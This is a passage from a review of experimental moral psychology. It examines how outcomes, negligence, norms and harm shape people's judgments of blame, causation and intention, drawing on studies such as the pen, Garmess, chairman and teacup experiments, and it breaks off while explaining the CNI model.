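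Their results also conflict with Cushman's, because judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness in their experiments and judgments of punishment in his. The effect of outcomes on blame may depend partly on whether researchers ask about the act or the result. Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserved, which participants could take to include blame for the burn. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone", and both mothers had done that. Nobody can blame Beth for a death that did not occur, but people can still think she is just as blameworthy as the other mother for leaving the room.

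### Perceived risk and negligence

Kneer and Machery also investigated why people judge Anna more harshly when they read only about her. Readers know that the boy drowned, so they might assume that Anna knew it would happen. Or they might think that an accident was more likely in her case and that she should have foreseen it and taken more care, which would make her seem more negligent than Beth.

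To compare these explanations, they had 566 people read one of the bath stories, judge how wrongly the mother had acted or how much punishment she deserved, and then answer questions about the risk and her state of mind. Participants thought that Anna and Beth had known and believed much the same things. But they agreed more strongly that Anna *should* have believed an accident was highly probable (5.72 against 5.18 for Beth on a 7-point scale). They also put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent for Anna and 47 per cent for Beth.

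Kneer and Machery then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect remains once a third factor is held constant. They tested blame this way only with the toymaker story. Once they accounted for perceived probability and negligence, they could no longer detect an effect of the outcome on blame, but the outcome still had a direct effect on punishment.

This is close to the strong claim that outcomes affect blame only as evidence of a violation. But failing to detect a direct effect in a sample of 254 does not prove that there is none. Participants also gave their moral judgments before they answered the questions about negligence, so some may have blamed the toymaker first and then called him careless to justify it, as Alicke would expect.

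Kneer and Skoczeń reversed the order of the questions in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023). In their story, a strawberry farmer houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes there will be no flood this year and spends the money on new kitchens instead of flood protection. Either the river stays low, or a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. The 169 participants rated risk and negligence first and blame and punishment last. They again rated the farmer as more negligent when the houses flooded, and the outcome had no detectable direct effect on blame. Perceived risk and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment. Asking about negligence before blame makes Alicke's explanation less likely, though participants may have privately blamed the farmer before the first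 question.

### Varying how careless the agent is

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) varied the agent's carelessness as well as the outcome. They noted that most earlier experiments had not told participants whether the agent took precautions. A participant who learns that Jenny burned her partner by accident may reasonably suppose that she should have checked with the teacher or suggested gloves. The effect that Cushman attributed to the burn may therefore have come from carelessness that participants inferred.

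Nobes and colleagues adapted a story that Alicke and Davis had used in 1989. Peter Garmess comes home while his family is away, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom with either a gun or a baseball bat, depending on the version. The man is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had her keys and was collecting some of her things. In the first experiment, 300 people, most of them British, gave ratings from 0 to 10. They recommended two points more punishment if the victim was the boyfriend, and their higher ratings of Garmess's negligence accounted for 1.66 of those points. With negligence held constant, they blamed him slightly less for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar.

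Both versions ended with a death, so the difference between the outcomes was modest. In the second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar ran off unharmed in one version and the boyfriend still died in the other. Nobes and colleagues also added a version in which Garmess had no weapon and only called out. The startled man fell down the stairs, and if he was the boyfriend, he hit his head and died.

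When Garmess was unarmed, the outcome made no reliable difference to participants' ratings of punishment, blame or wrongness, which were low even if the boyfriend died. When people did not consider him careless, they blamed him little for a death he had helped to cause, contrary to what an outcome-only theory would predict.

When he was armed, the outcome mattered, especially for punishment. For each extra point of severity they gave the outcome, participants added 0.44 of a point of punishment. Of this, 0.24 was a direct effect, meaning that ratings of negligence, causal responsibility and intention did not explain it. For blame, the total was 0.35, of which only 0.07 was direct. The direct effect on blame was not statistically significant in the mediation analysis but was in a regression. If this small effect is real, it is evidence against the strong claim.

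Most people who thought Garmess careless still gave him little or no punishment if the burglar escaped. Nobes and colleagues infer that people follow a conjunction rule, punishing an accident if and only if the agent was negligent and the outcome was bad. A 2022 study by Nobes and Martin supports this, using a story about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. The share of participants who would have jailed her was 3.1 per cent if the pile contained sticks and 79.8 per cent if it contained two children. People also punish accidents in games played for money.

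Nobes and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that people punish negligence mainly when it causes harm because punishment signals to the offender and to onlookers that such an outcome must not happen again. They do not think that people reason this way. People usually punish because they feel that the offender deserves it, but that feeling may be strongest where punishment is most likely to deter.

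Not all studies agree with theirs. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis also tested an unarmed version of the Garmess story, and their participants blamed him slightly but significantly more when the victim was innocent. The effect of the weapon has also varied. In Canada, Enzle and Hawkins found that the outcome affected blame only when Garmess used a gun, but in the first experiment by Nobes and colleagues, whose participants were mainly British, it affected blame only when he used a bat. Nobes and colleagues point out that almost nobody in Britain plays baseball, so keeping a bat under the bed may look almost as sinister there as keeping a gun.

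### How large the outcome effect is

Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that Robbennolt published in 2000. On average, the severity of an outcome correlated .08 with judgments of responsibility and .17 with blame. Squaring these correlations shows that severity explained under 1 per cent of the variation in responsibility judgments and about 3 per cent of the variation in blame. Malle and colleagues use the same figures to argue that outcomes matter little.

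Cushman's very different figure for blame, 22 per cent, is not directly comparable with the meta-analysis's result. He measured variation in the average ratings of carefully matched stories and compared harm with no harm at all, whereas the meta-analysis covers people who disagree for many other reasons. The average correlation can also be small when the effect is very large in particular cases, as with the children in the leaves.

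Greene, Johns and Bowman (1999), in *The Effects of Injury Severity on Jury Negligence Decisions*, gave mock jurors a negligence case about a car accident and varied both the defendant's care and the severity of the injuries. By law, jurors should decide liability by the defendant's conduct alone. His conduct strongly affected their judgments, but the severity of the injuries also had a smaller effect.

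### Evidence or hindsight bias

If bad outcomes make people see more negligence, they may be learning from the outcome or making a mistake. Nobes and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call updating. An accident is evidence that the situation was dangerous, and a sensible observer takes account of it. Kneer and colleagues favour the second and attribute the effect to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was after learning that it happened.

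It is hard to tell these apart using the ratings, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a reader's opinion of the risk has the weight of *n* earlier baths, *k* of which ended in an accident. The reader's estimate should be (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) after another accident and *k*/(*n* + 1) after a safe bath, a difference of 1/(*n* + 1). The estimates for Anna and Beth differed by about 11 percentage points, which is what a rational reader would show if *n* were about eight. Few adults know how often a toddler gets into trouble during five minutes alone beside a full tub, so a change this large may be rational even though most adults know of many more than eight baths.

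Even if people are right to revise their estimate of the risk, it may be wrong to blame the mother on the basis of the new estimate. Kneer and Machery argue that negligence depends on how probable the accident was when the agent acted, judged without knowledge of what followed. Someone who favours updating can reply that readers learn from the drowning how dangerous the situation had been, and that a parent should already have known this.

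The flood story gives some support to hindsight bias. In it, nobody saw the downpour coming, which should count in the farmer's favour, yet people rated her as more negligent when the river flooded than when it stayed low. The Garmess story gives more support to updating. Readers of the burglar version may never consider that the man upstairs could be innocent. Readers of the other ending do consider it, and may then realise that Garmess should have called out before he fired.

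Kneer and Skoczeń report that the outcome effect shrinks when the same people judge both endings, and they regard this as evidence of bias. But the effect would also shrink if people were rationally updating their estimate of the risk after learning the outcome, because a reader who has both endings has the same information about the risk in each case and no reason to rate one agent as more negligent. Kneer and Skoczeń also reduced the effect somewhat by having people estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, or imagine a different ending. They reduced it most by having an expert tell people the actual probability of harm. That would correct a bias, but it would also leave a rational reader with nothing more to learn about the risk from the outcome.

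A better test would use an accident whose exact odds people already know, so that they could learn nothing about the risk from the outcome. If they still gave a higher probability after the accident, they would be making a mistake. For now, updating probably explains part of the effect and hindsight bias another part, in proportions that vary from story to story. The two explanations differ on how well people reason, but on both, the outcome affects blame mainly by making the agent seem more careless, as the norm view predicts.

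### What these experiments leave constant

When Jenny tries to burn her partner's hand, she breaks a rule that everyone who reads the story accepts. Cushman varied what she believed, what she wanted and what happened, but never the rule. His results are compatible with the idea that people judge her for violating a norm against hurting others, but they would look the same if people simply disliked anyone who expected to cause harm.

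These two explanations make different predictions about a boxer. He expects to hurt his opponent, wants to and succeeds, so his case has all three features that made Jenny's the worst. Spectators don't blame him, because the rules of boxing permit the blow. They would blame him for throwing the same punch after the bell. None of the experiments described here includes a comparison like this.

The work on negligence comes closer, because a negligent person falls short of the care he owes. But ratings of negligence may already include some of the blame researchers want to explain. When Nobes and colleagues changed Garmess's weapon, they also changed how dangerous his action was. People may have blamed the unarmed man less because he followed a norm of caution or because shouting is safer than shooting.

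## Experiments that keep the outcome fixed and change the norm

To isolate the effect of a norm, researchers need stories like the boxer's, in which people do the same things with the same results and only the rule differs. Most researchers who have written such stories asked participants who caused the outcome or whether someone brought it about intentionally, but seldom asked how much blame anyone deserved. In the path model, observers judge cause and intention before they assign blame, so the results are indirect evidence about blame.

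### The professor and the pens

The best-known story comes from *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008). The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, although the receptionist repeatedly e-mails the professors to remind them of the rule. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

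The shortage depended equally on Professor Smith and the assistant, but participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had. Causal judgments were already well known to affect moral ones, since people who learn that an act killed ten children will tend to think the act wrong. Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgments can also affect causal ones.

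The professor and the assistant differ in more than their right to take pens, however. Readers may expect more of professors, or like them less. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) describe a later version by Phillips and colleagues that deals with this by allowing both groups to take pens, which both usually do. Participants who read this version were significantly less inclined to say that the professor had caused the problem, although he had still taken the pen and left the receptionist in the same difficulty.

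The rule (the prescriptive norm) also counts for more than habit (the descriptive norm). Roxborough and Cumby told participants that the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors always took them despite the ban. On the whole, participants named the professor. They would have named the assistant if they were simply picking out the unusual behaviour, because assistants never took pens.

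Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong kept the story the same and compared readers with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia. They found that these readers also disagreed about what the people who performed these acts had caused. This extends the effect to norms that participants really hold, but people who disagree about abortion also disagree about many other things, so the two versions of the pen story make a cleaner comparison.

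### The normal alternative

One explanation for why a rule about pens affects who people think caused a shortage is how they think about causes in general. They imagine that something had gone differently and consider whether the outcome would still have occurred. Countless things could have gone differently, so they consider only some of them. A dropped match starts a forest fire only if the air contains oxygen, but hardly anyone would call the oxygen the cause, because hardly anyone imagines the air without it.

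On this account, people mostly imagine alternatives that are normal, meaning usual or right. They readily imagine Professor Smith leaving the pens alone, which would have let the receptionist write down her message, but they rarely imagine the assistant doing so, because he was entitled to a pen. Icard and colleagues cite independent evidence that when asked how a story might have gone otherwise, people tend to mention common or morally good possibilities. People also rate alternatives that conform to a norm as more relevant.

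Icard and colleagues turned the idea into a measure of how strongly people will regard an event C as a cause when another event A also contributed. P(C) represents how normal C is, from 0 to 1, based on both how often such events happen and whether a norm permits them. How people combine the two is an open question. The measure describes someone who imagines the situation many times, with C happening in a proportion P(C) of those imagined cases.

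- *Necessity*: when C does not happen, she leaves A as it really was and checks whether the outcome disappears.
- *Sufficiency*: when C does happen, she lets A vary and checks whether the outcome still occurs.

The strength of C is the proportion of replays that pass the check:

strength = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

In the pen story the shortage needs both people. Necessity is therefore 1, because one pen would have remained if either of them had held back. Sufficiency is P(A), because one person's taking a pen leads to a shortage only if the other takes one too. Suppose that normality is 0.1 for the professor's forbidden act and 0.9 for the assistant's permitted one:

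- Professor: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Assistant: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If the department let everyone take pens, and normality were 0.9 for both the professor and the assistant, each would score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. With these numbers, the ban hardly changes the professor's score but greatly reduces the assistant's, although the assistant acts the same way in both cases.

Kominsky and colleagues had already found that one person's violation can reduce how much people see someone else as a cause. In their story, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector that responds only to two people. Participants considered Suzy less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be there. They made similar judgments about a game in which Alex wins if his coin lands heads and his dice total is high enough. They considered the coin less of a cause of his win when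 he needed more than 11 from two dice than when he needed more than 2. An unlikely roll doesn't break any rule, so blame can hardly explain that result.

### When either cause is enough

More surprisingly, the measure predicts that people will regard the rule-breaker as *less* of a cause when either act alone is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the receptionist has two pens left and needs both, and the professor and the assistant each take one. Necessity is now 0, because the other person's act would have caused the shortage anyway, and sufficiency is 1. Strength therefore equals P(C), which is 0.1 for the professor and 0.9 for the assistant.

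Icard and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on this possibility, tested it online with 480 Americans, each of whom read one story. They analyzed the ratings of the 426 who correctly answered questions about the rule and how the outcome came about. In the four sets of stories, Suzy always followed the rules, while Billy either followed them or broke one, for example by ignoring a signal before a bridge collapsed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. In a second experiment, the researchers analyzed responses from 370 people to new stories in which the event was either usual or unusual and broke no rule. The table gives the average ratings.

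| | Both causes needed: norm broken | Both causes needed: norm kept | Either cause enough: norm broken | Either cause enough: norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive norm | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical norm | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four differences went in the predicted direction. When Billy broke a norm, participants judged him to be more of a cause if the outcome required both agents, but less of a cause if either agent alone was enough.

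The measure predicts the size of the effects less well. When both causes are needed, strength can be rewritten as 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)). If breaking a rule lowers P(C) by *d*, strength rises by *d* × (1 − P(A)). When either cause is enough, strength falls by *d*. The fall should therefore be at least as large as the rise, whatever the probabilities. In the experiment on rules, however, ratings rose by 2.24 points and fell by only 0.93. Icard and colleagues claim to predict only the direction of the effects, and ratings need not increase in proportion to strength.

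With unusual events, the rise and fall were closer, at 1.00 and 0.78. Breaking a rule may therefore have a second effect that raises causal ratings in both situations, perhaps because people disapprove of the rule-breaker. The two experiments used different stories, so this comparison is only suggestive. Neither experiment tested whether people replay situations in their heads. The measure could predict people's judgments correctly even if they reach them in some other way.

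### Accountability or blame

Samland and Waldmann (2016) suspect that participants answer a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. Participants may take "Did Professor Smith cause the problem?" to mean "Did his action help to bring it about?" or "Is he accountable for it?" Those who take it the second way will name the person who broke the rule, so their answers don't show how they think causation works. This explanation is plausible, especially when the outcome is a "problem" and the possible causes are people.

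In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) had participants read about a driver who has an accident while speeding to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. More people named the driver as the primary cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine. Alicke concluded that when several things contribute to a bad outcome, people select the most blameworthy act as the main cause.

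The rule in the pen story forbids the act that contributed to the shortage, but the law against cocaine has nothing to do with driving, and both drivers broke the speed limit. If people imagine the normal alternative to speeding, they should imagine both men driving slowly, with the same benefit to everyone else on the road. A defender of that account could say that people instead imagine the one driver without the cocaine, and so without a reason to hurry, but are less likely to imagine the other driver without the present, because having a present to hide is normal. That would explain the result, but it also shows how much the account depends on guesses about which alternative people imagine.

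In *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control*, Alicke, Rose and Bloom apply the culpable control model to causal judgments and argue that people exaggerate the causal role of someone they already want to blame. They discuss a story by Hitchcock and Knobe in which a doctor approves a drug for a patient although he knows that his hospital has banned it for its dangerous side effects. A pharmacist, whose signature is also required, approves it too. The patient recovers without side effects, and participants rate the doctor as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist. Hitchcock and Knobe thought this refuted Alicke's view because people would not blame the doctor for a good outcome.

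Alicke and colleagues reply that people can disapprove of the decision itself. If so, a good result should weaken their wish to blame the doctor, and a death should strengthen it. To test this, they varied both the doctor's conduct and the patient's fate. According to Icard and colleagues, both that work and their own experiment show that wrongdoing raises causal ratings less when the outcome is good. Their example is a story in which a car starts after Billy steals from a friend. The medical comparison does not quite isolate the norm, however, because the doctor's action also differed. The doctor who followed the policy refused the drug, and the one who broke the policy approved it.

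The cases in which either cause is enough are the main evidence against both of these explanations. If "cause" meant "accountable", or if people exaggerated the causal role of anyone they disapproved of, Billy should have received higher ratings whenever he broke a rule, but he received lower ones when Suzy alone would have been enough. A wish to blame could still contribute in other cases, and Icard and colleagues accept that several processes may be at work. Alicke and colleagues accept that norm violations alone explain causal judgments about machines, natural events and harmless human conduct. The disagreement is mainly about people who do something bad, the case that matters most for blame.

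### The chairman who does not care

Norms also affect whether people think someone acted intentionally. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that.

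Eighty-two per cent of those who read the first version said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of the others said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference in an experiment with 42 people. They read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill and knowingly sends his soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. Across both experiments, people who read about a harm gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and those who read about a benefit gave him 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

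Earlier work by Malle and Knobe had suggested that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Neither chairman was trying to affect the environment. Knobe suggested that people's greater readiness to blame than to praise might explain the difference. Judgments of praise or blame were correlated with judgments of intention at .53, though a correlation cannot show which judgment came first.

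The outcome differs between Knobe's two stories, because the environment ends up worse in one and better in the other. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) therefore lists the finding as an effect of whether the outcome is good or bad. But harming the environment also violates a norm, while helping it does not, so Knobe's design cannot separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the norm violation.

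Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, changed the norm and kept the outcome fixed. In their version, the chairman knows that the programme has a 25 per cent chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. In one case, the industry's standard allows companies to start such programmes if the chance of harm is below 45 per cent. In the other, the limit is 5 per cent. The chairman complies with the first standard and violates the second, while the risk, the harm and his indifference stay the same.

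A parallel story involves no moral norm. The new programme will turn the company's products, called Gizmos, black. In one version the industry convention is to make Gizmos darker than blue, so black ones follow it, and in the other it is to make them lighter than blue, so black ones break it. The experiment also included stories about a doctor and a trucking company. Each of 300 students at Berkeley read one of 12 stories and rated how appropriate it was to say that the agent had brought about the side effect intentionally. They gave higher ratings when the agent had violated the standard or convention.

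Uttich and Lombrozo explain this by what a violation reveals about a person's mind. A speaker who wears an academic gown at a graduation ceremony reveals nothing about her tastes, because everyone on the stage has to wear one. If she wears it to a café, people will look for a reason. A norm gives people a reason to comply, so someone who violates it must have had a stronger reason not to, or must care unusually little about it. On this view, people are drawing sensible conclusions about the chairman's state of mind, which need not involve moral bias or a wish to blame.

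The result for the Gizmos fits this explanation well, since people seem to have little reason to want to blame a man for making them black. The evidence that moral norms and conventions have equally large effects is weaker. The experiment found no statistically significant difference between them, but with only 25 people reading each story, it could easily have missed one. In the environmental story, a 5 per cent limit may also teach readers that a 25 per cent risk is serious, so they may be responding to how bad the harm seems rather than to the violation. Uttich and Lombrozo anticipated this and repeated their main findings with side effects that people already had strong moral opinions about. In a third experiment, people also made stronger predictions about an agent's future behaviour when the agent had violated a norm, as the theory requires.

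Papadopoulos (2024) later found a conflicting result. The study used psychiatric diagnoses to vary which norms participants would apply to the agent, but their ratings of intention did not change. This counts against the theory if the diagnoses changed what participants thought the agent ought to do. The diagnoses may instead have changed what participants thought he could understand or control. Changing an industry standard is a more direct way to change a norm.

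### From cause to blame

Causing harm is not enough for blame. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) describes a wedding guest, Ralph, who slips and knocks over the cake. He caused the damage, but he didn't mean to, and people may conclude only that he is clumsy. Causation still matters, as Cushman showed with the welder whose partner was burned by a different piece of metal. To get from "Professor Smith caused the problem" to "Professor Smith is to blame", an observer needs to know several other things.

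She needs to know whether he knew the rule, and the receptionist's e-mails suggest he did. A new colleague who had never seen the e-mails would break the same rule. The measure of causal strength has no term for what the agent knows, so it would give the colleague the same score if readers considered his act equally abnormal. The path model implies that people should blame him less, because he could not have been expected to comply. If "cause" means "accountable", as Samland and Waldmann propose, people should also call him less of a cause.

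The observer also has to decide what she is blaming Professor Smith for. He took the pen on purpose, but he did not mean to cause a shortage and could hardly have foreseen one, since taking one pen seldom leaves an office without any. She might therefore blame him a good deal for ignoring the e-mails and only a little for the lost message.

The distinction between causation and blame is especially important when either cause alone is enough to produce the outcome. Participants regarded Billy as less of a cause of the outcome when he broke a rule. They could still have blamed him more for breaking the rule while blaming him less for the outcome, so causal ratings cannot be used as a substitute for ratings of blame.

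The experiments also complicate the order of steps in the path model, where norms enter at the start and again at the obligation step. Participants in the pen study apparently used the rule between those steps, when they decided who had caused the shortage, and Uttich and Lombrozo's participants used norms to judge intention. In the path model, the visitor who held the playground gate open escapes blame because he had no duty to watch for dogs. But if he is like the assistant with the pen, many observers will hardly think of him as a cause and so will never consider his duties.

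Knobe asked people about blame after changing what happened to the environment. The pen studies changed the rule, but they asked about causes. If researchers changed only the rule about pens and found that people blamed the professor more when he broke it, they would still need to find out whether the rule affected blame through his causal role, his apparent intention, or his duty to leave the pens where they were.

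## Broken rules without harm, and rules that may be broken

When the professor took the pen, the receptionist could not write down a message. Other violations seem to harm nobody, yet people still condemn some of them. People also approve of some acts that plainly break a rule. Both facts matter for the claim that a norm violation starts the process of blame. A violation alone is not enough to start it if blame also needs a victim. And if people can see a violation and still approve, something else must determine how they judge it.

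### Condemning an act that hurts nobody

In moral psychology's best-known story of a harmless act, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while travelling together in France. They use two forms of contraception, and the story makes clear that they come to no harm. Most people immediately call it wrong. When they look for reasons, they mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or they mention emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many end by saying they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is.

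Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named this reaction in *Moral dumbfounding*. Haidt concluded that people condemn such acts by intuition and then mention harm to try to justify their verdict. If he is right, people can condemn an act without seeing any harm in it.

There is less evidence for moral dumbfounding than its fame suggests. In the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, McHugh (2018) pointed out that the only direct evidence came from one study by Björklund and colleagues, which appeared as a Lund University psychology department report, not a journal article. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) re-examined the story in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, and defenders of harm-based theories cite their work as showing that participants see substantial harm in it. A reader who doubts that siblings could have sex without hurting each other has not accepted the story's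 premise, so she has a reason for her judgment even if the interviewer has ruled it out.

It is also unclear what counts as a reason. A participant who says "because brothers and sisters mustn't" has named a norm, though an interviewer may think she has only repeated her verdict. Mallon and Nichols, in *Dual processes and moral rules*, complain that psychologists fail to distinguish explaining a judgment from justifying it. A rule against incest may fully explain why someone condemns Julie and Mark, even if she cannot justify the rule. Dumbfounded people would then be applying a norm they can't defend, as we might expect if they learned it as children and nobody told them what it was for.

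This evidence does not show that people *blame* others when no one is harmed. Malle and colleagues object that the interviews were about wrongness, and in a survey by O'Hara and colleagues, people rated victimless acts less blameworthy than wrong. People may therefore judge a victimless violation wrong but assign less blame for it.

### Moral rules and conventions

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues studied how people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Researchers usually ask people to imagine that someone in charge has cancelled a rule. Most children accept that wearing pyjamas to school is fine if a teacher allows it, but they still think hitting is wrong even if she allows that. People think moral rules also apply in other places and don't depend on authority, while a convention lasts only as long as the group or its leaders keep it.

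Any theory that refers simply to "norm violations" has difficulty explaining why people react differently to different violations. A school may state its rules about clothing and hitting in the same words and enforce them equally well, yet pupils react differently when someone breaks them. Something other than the existence of a norm must account for the difference. Researchers in Turiel's tradition explain it by the presence of a victim, since both children and adults consider whether someone suffers when they distinguish immoral acts from merely unconventional ones.

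Schein and Gray (2018) build a general theory on this idea in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*. They propose that people judge an act immoral when it violates a norm, arouses negative feeling, and seems harmful. They support this with cases in which at least one component is missing. Giving a stranger a million dollars violates expectations, but nobody feels bad about it or calls it immoral. A diner who spits in his own soup before eating it violates a norm and disgusts everyone at the table, but Schein and Gray think his act still falls short of immoral because it hurts nobody.

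The diner who spits in his own soup is a contested example. Schein and Gray take it from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who holds that a norm backed by strong negative feeling is enough to make a violation immoral. If he is right, people should morally condemn the diner even when they see no victim. Asking people whether the act is "wrong" won't settle the matter, because they also call spelling mistakes wrong. It would be more informative to ask whether the act would be all right in a restaurant that allowed it, and how much blame the diner deserves.

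### Harm in the eye of the judge

Schein and Gray use "harm" to mean something people perceive, usually without reasoning about it, when an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. They call the agent and victim a dyad, hence the name of the theory. People who read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, judge that he did something immoral. "Gish" is not a word, so they do not know what he did, but they recognise an agent and a victim.

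Because harm depends on the observer, an act that researchers call harmless may look harmful to the people who condemn it. Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the 1970s, believed they would damage children's souls, then the family, and eventually the nation. On this theory, she and her opponents agreed that hurting people is wrong but disagreed about who was being hurt. Schein and Gray also object that the "harmless" acts in experiments tend to be bizarre, such as eating a dog or having sex with a corpse. Strangeness is also a departure from a norm, so these stories cannot show that people are reacting to impurity.

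In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray tested the theory on acts people find disgusting. In three studies, perceived harm statistically accounted for much of the link between disgust and moral condemnation, even for supposedly harmless violations of purity. In many cases the link disappeared once they controlled for perceived harm.

Schein and Gray's theory predicts that ratings of harm and condemnation will rise together, but Haidt would predict this too. Schein and Gray themselves say that harmful acts seem immoral and that immoral acts come to seem harmful. If people first condemned Julie and Mark and then imagined the damage, the two ratings would still rise together, so studies that only measure them cannot show which came first.

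In a later experiment, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) manipulated feeling instead of only measuring it. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* separates bodily arousal, or gut feeling, from a person's appraisal of an act as disgusting. The researchers gave volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and asked them to judge both everyday wrongs and unusual violations of purity. The drug did not directly change how immoral the acts seemed. Perceived harm predicted condemnation for both kinds of act, while appraisals of disgust mattered mainly for the unusual ones. These results weaken the idea that moral judgments simply reflect gut feelings. They give less support to the idea that harm is the only thing people care about, because the experimenters did not manipulate perceived harm.

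Critics doubt that perceived harm alone can explain moral judgment. An essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology raises the question of whether the claims of dyadic morality are too good to be true. Other researchers have found that perceived injustice, impurity and disrespect for authority help to predict what people condemn, in addition to perceived harm. An employer who pays one worker less than another for the same job may harm her, but "unfair" seems to describe people's objection better than "harmful" does.

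Schein and Gray's theory conflicts with the norm view less than it first appears to. They accept that moral violations always violate norms, and deny only that a norm violation is sufficient for moral condemnation. The weak claim, that people consider blame only after they perceive a violation, does not require a violation to be sufficient. The loose dog that hurts nobody is a harder case for Schein and Gray. They can answer that people see a risk to children and treat it as harm. But if possible harm counts, a theory based on harm is difficult to distinguish from one based on a norm against endangering others.

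Researchers could separate the effect of breaking a rule from the effect of causing harm by using a rule that protects nobody. Uttich and Lombrozo's story about the black Gizmos comes close, since breaking that convention neither disgusted nor injured anyone. But they did not ask participants how much the chairman was to blame. If participants had blamed him clearly more for breaking the convention than for following it, that would have counted against the idea that blame needs a victim.

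### The broken teacup

Other studies start from a rule that someone has certainly broken. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) rewrote the trolley dilemmas with teacups in place of people. A mother forbids her child to break any teacups. Later the child finds a toy about to smash five of them and can save them only by breaking a sixth. In one version, the child diverts a toy train onto a track where it breaks one cup. In another, the child throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it.

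In the original dilemmas, people object much more to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley than to diverting it so that it kills one person. One explanation is that the thought of pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction. Few people feel strongly about teacups, but Nichols and Mallon found a parallel difference in their teacup dilemmas, where participants were more likely to say that the child who threw the cup had broken the rule. They concluded that emotion cannot be the whole explanation, and that people apply rules even when little is at stake.

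Participants could say that the child had broken the rule and also that the act was acceptable, all things considered. In a third experiment, Nichols and Mallon confirmed that people distinguish between whether an action violates a *moral* rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. Nichols and Mallon suggest that the overall judgment depends on rules, emotional responses, and how people weigh good and bad consequences.

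The path model can accommodate this. The child broke the cup on purpose, so observers consider the child's reasons, and saving five cups is a good reason. The experiment is useful because it records separately whether people think a rule was broken and whether they think the act was acceptable. A researcher who asked only about acceptability would get a "yes" and might conclude that people had not noticed the rule.

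How much a rule counts also depends on what people compare. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) asked people about policies that either knowingly harmed a resource to prevent greater harm to it or allowed the greater harm. When participants judged one decision in isolation, their approval of doing harm depended on how far they endorsed moral rules. When they saw both decisions together, total harm influenced their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. Comparing Kneer and Machery's two mothers, by contrast, made most people ignore the outcome. Those mothers differed only in luck, whereas Bartels's policymakers had chosen different amounts of harm. Comparison seems to draw attention to what the people in the stories chose, rather than favouring norms or outcomes as such.

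### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Sacrificial dilemmas are a flawed measure of respect for norms. A person who would push a man off a footbridge to save five others may care a great deal about the five, or may care very little about killing. People with many psychopathic traits are more willing to push, and they seem unlikely to be unusually concerned for the greater good. A person who refuses to push may be following a norm against killing, or may prefer to do nothing.

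Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* to separate these possibilities. The model uses four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, the reader is a hospital director in a developing country, and a foreign student there has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a drug that stops the virus from spreading but will kill her, because she has an immune deficiency. A norm forbids giving her the drug. In the other two, the virus will kill her unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading it. A norm requires the director to send her home. Within each pair, the researchers vary whether the virus is deadly to children and old people or causes others only stomach cramps.

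The model describes the answers with three numbers between 0 and 1. With probability *C*, an answer follows the consequences. If it does not, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability *I*, so an *I* above 0.5 means a general preference for doing nothing. For the lethal drug and the deadly virus, the norm favours inaction but the consequences favour action:

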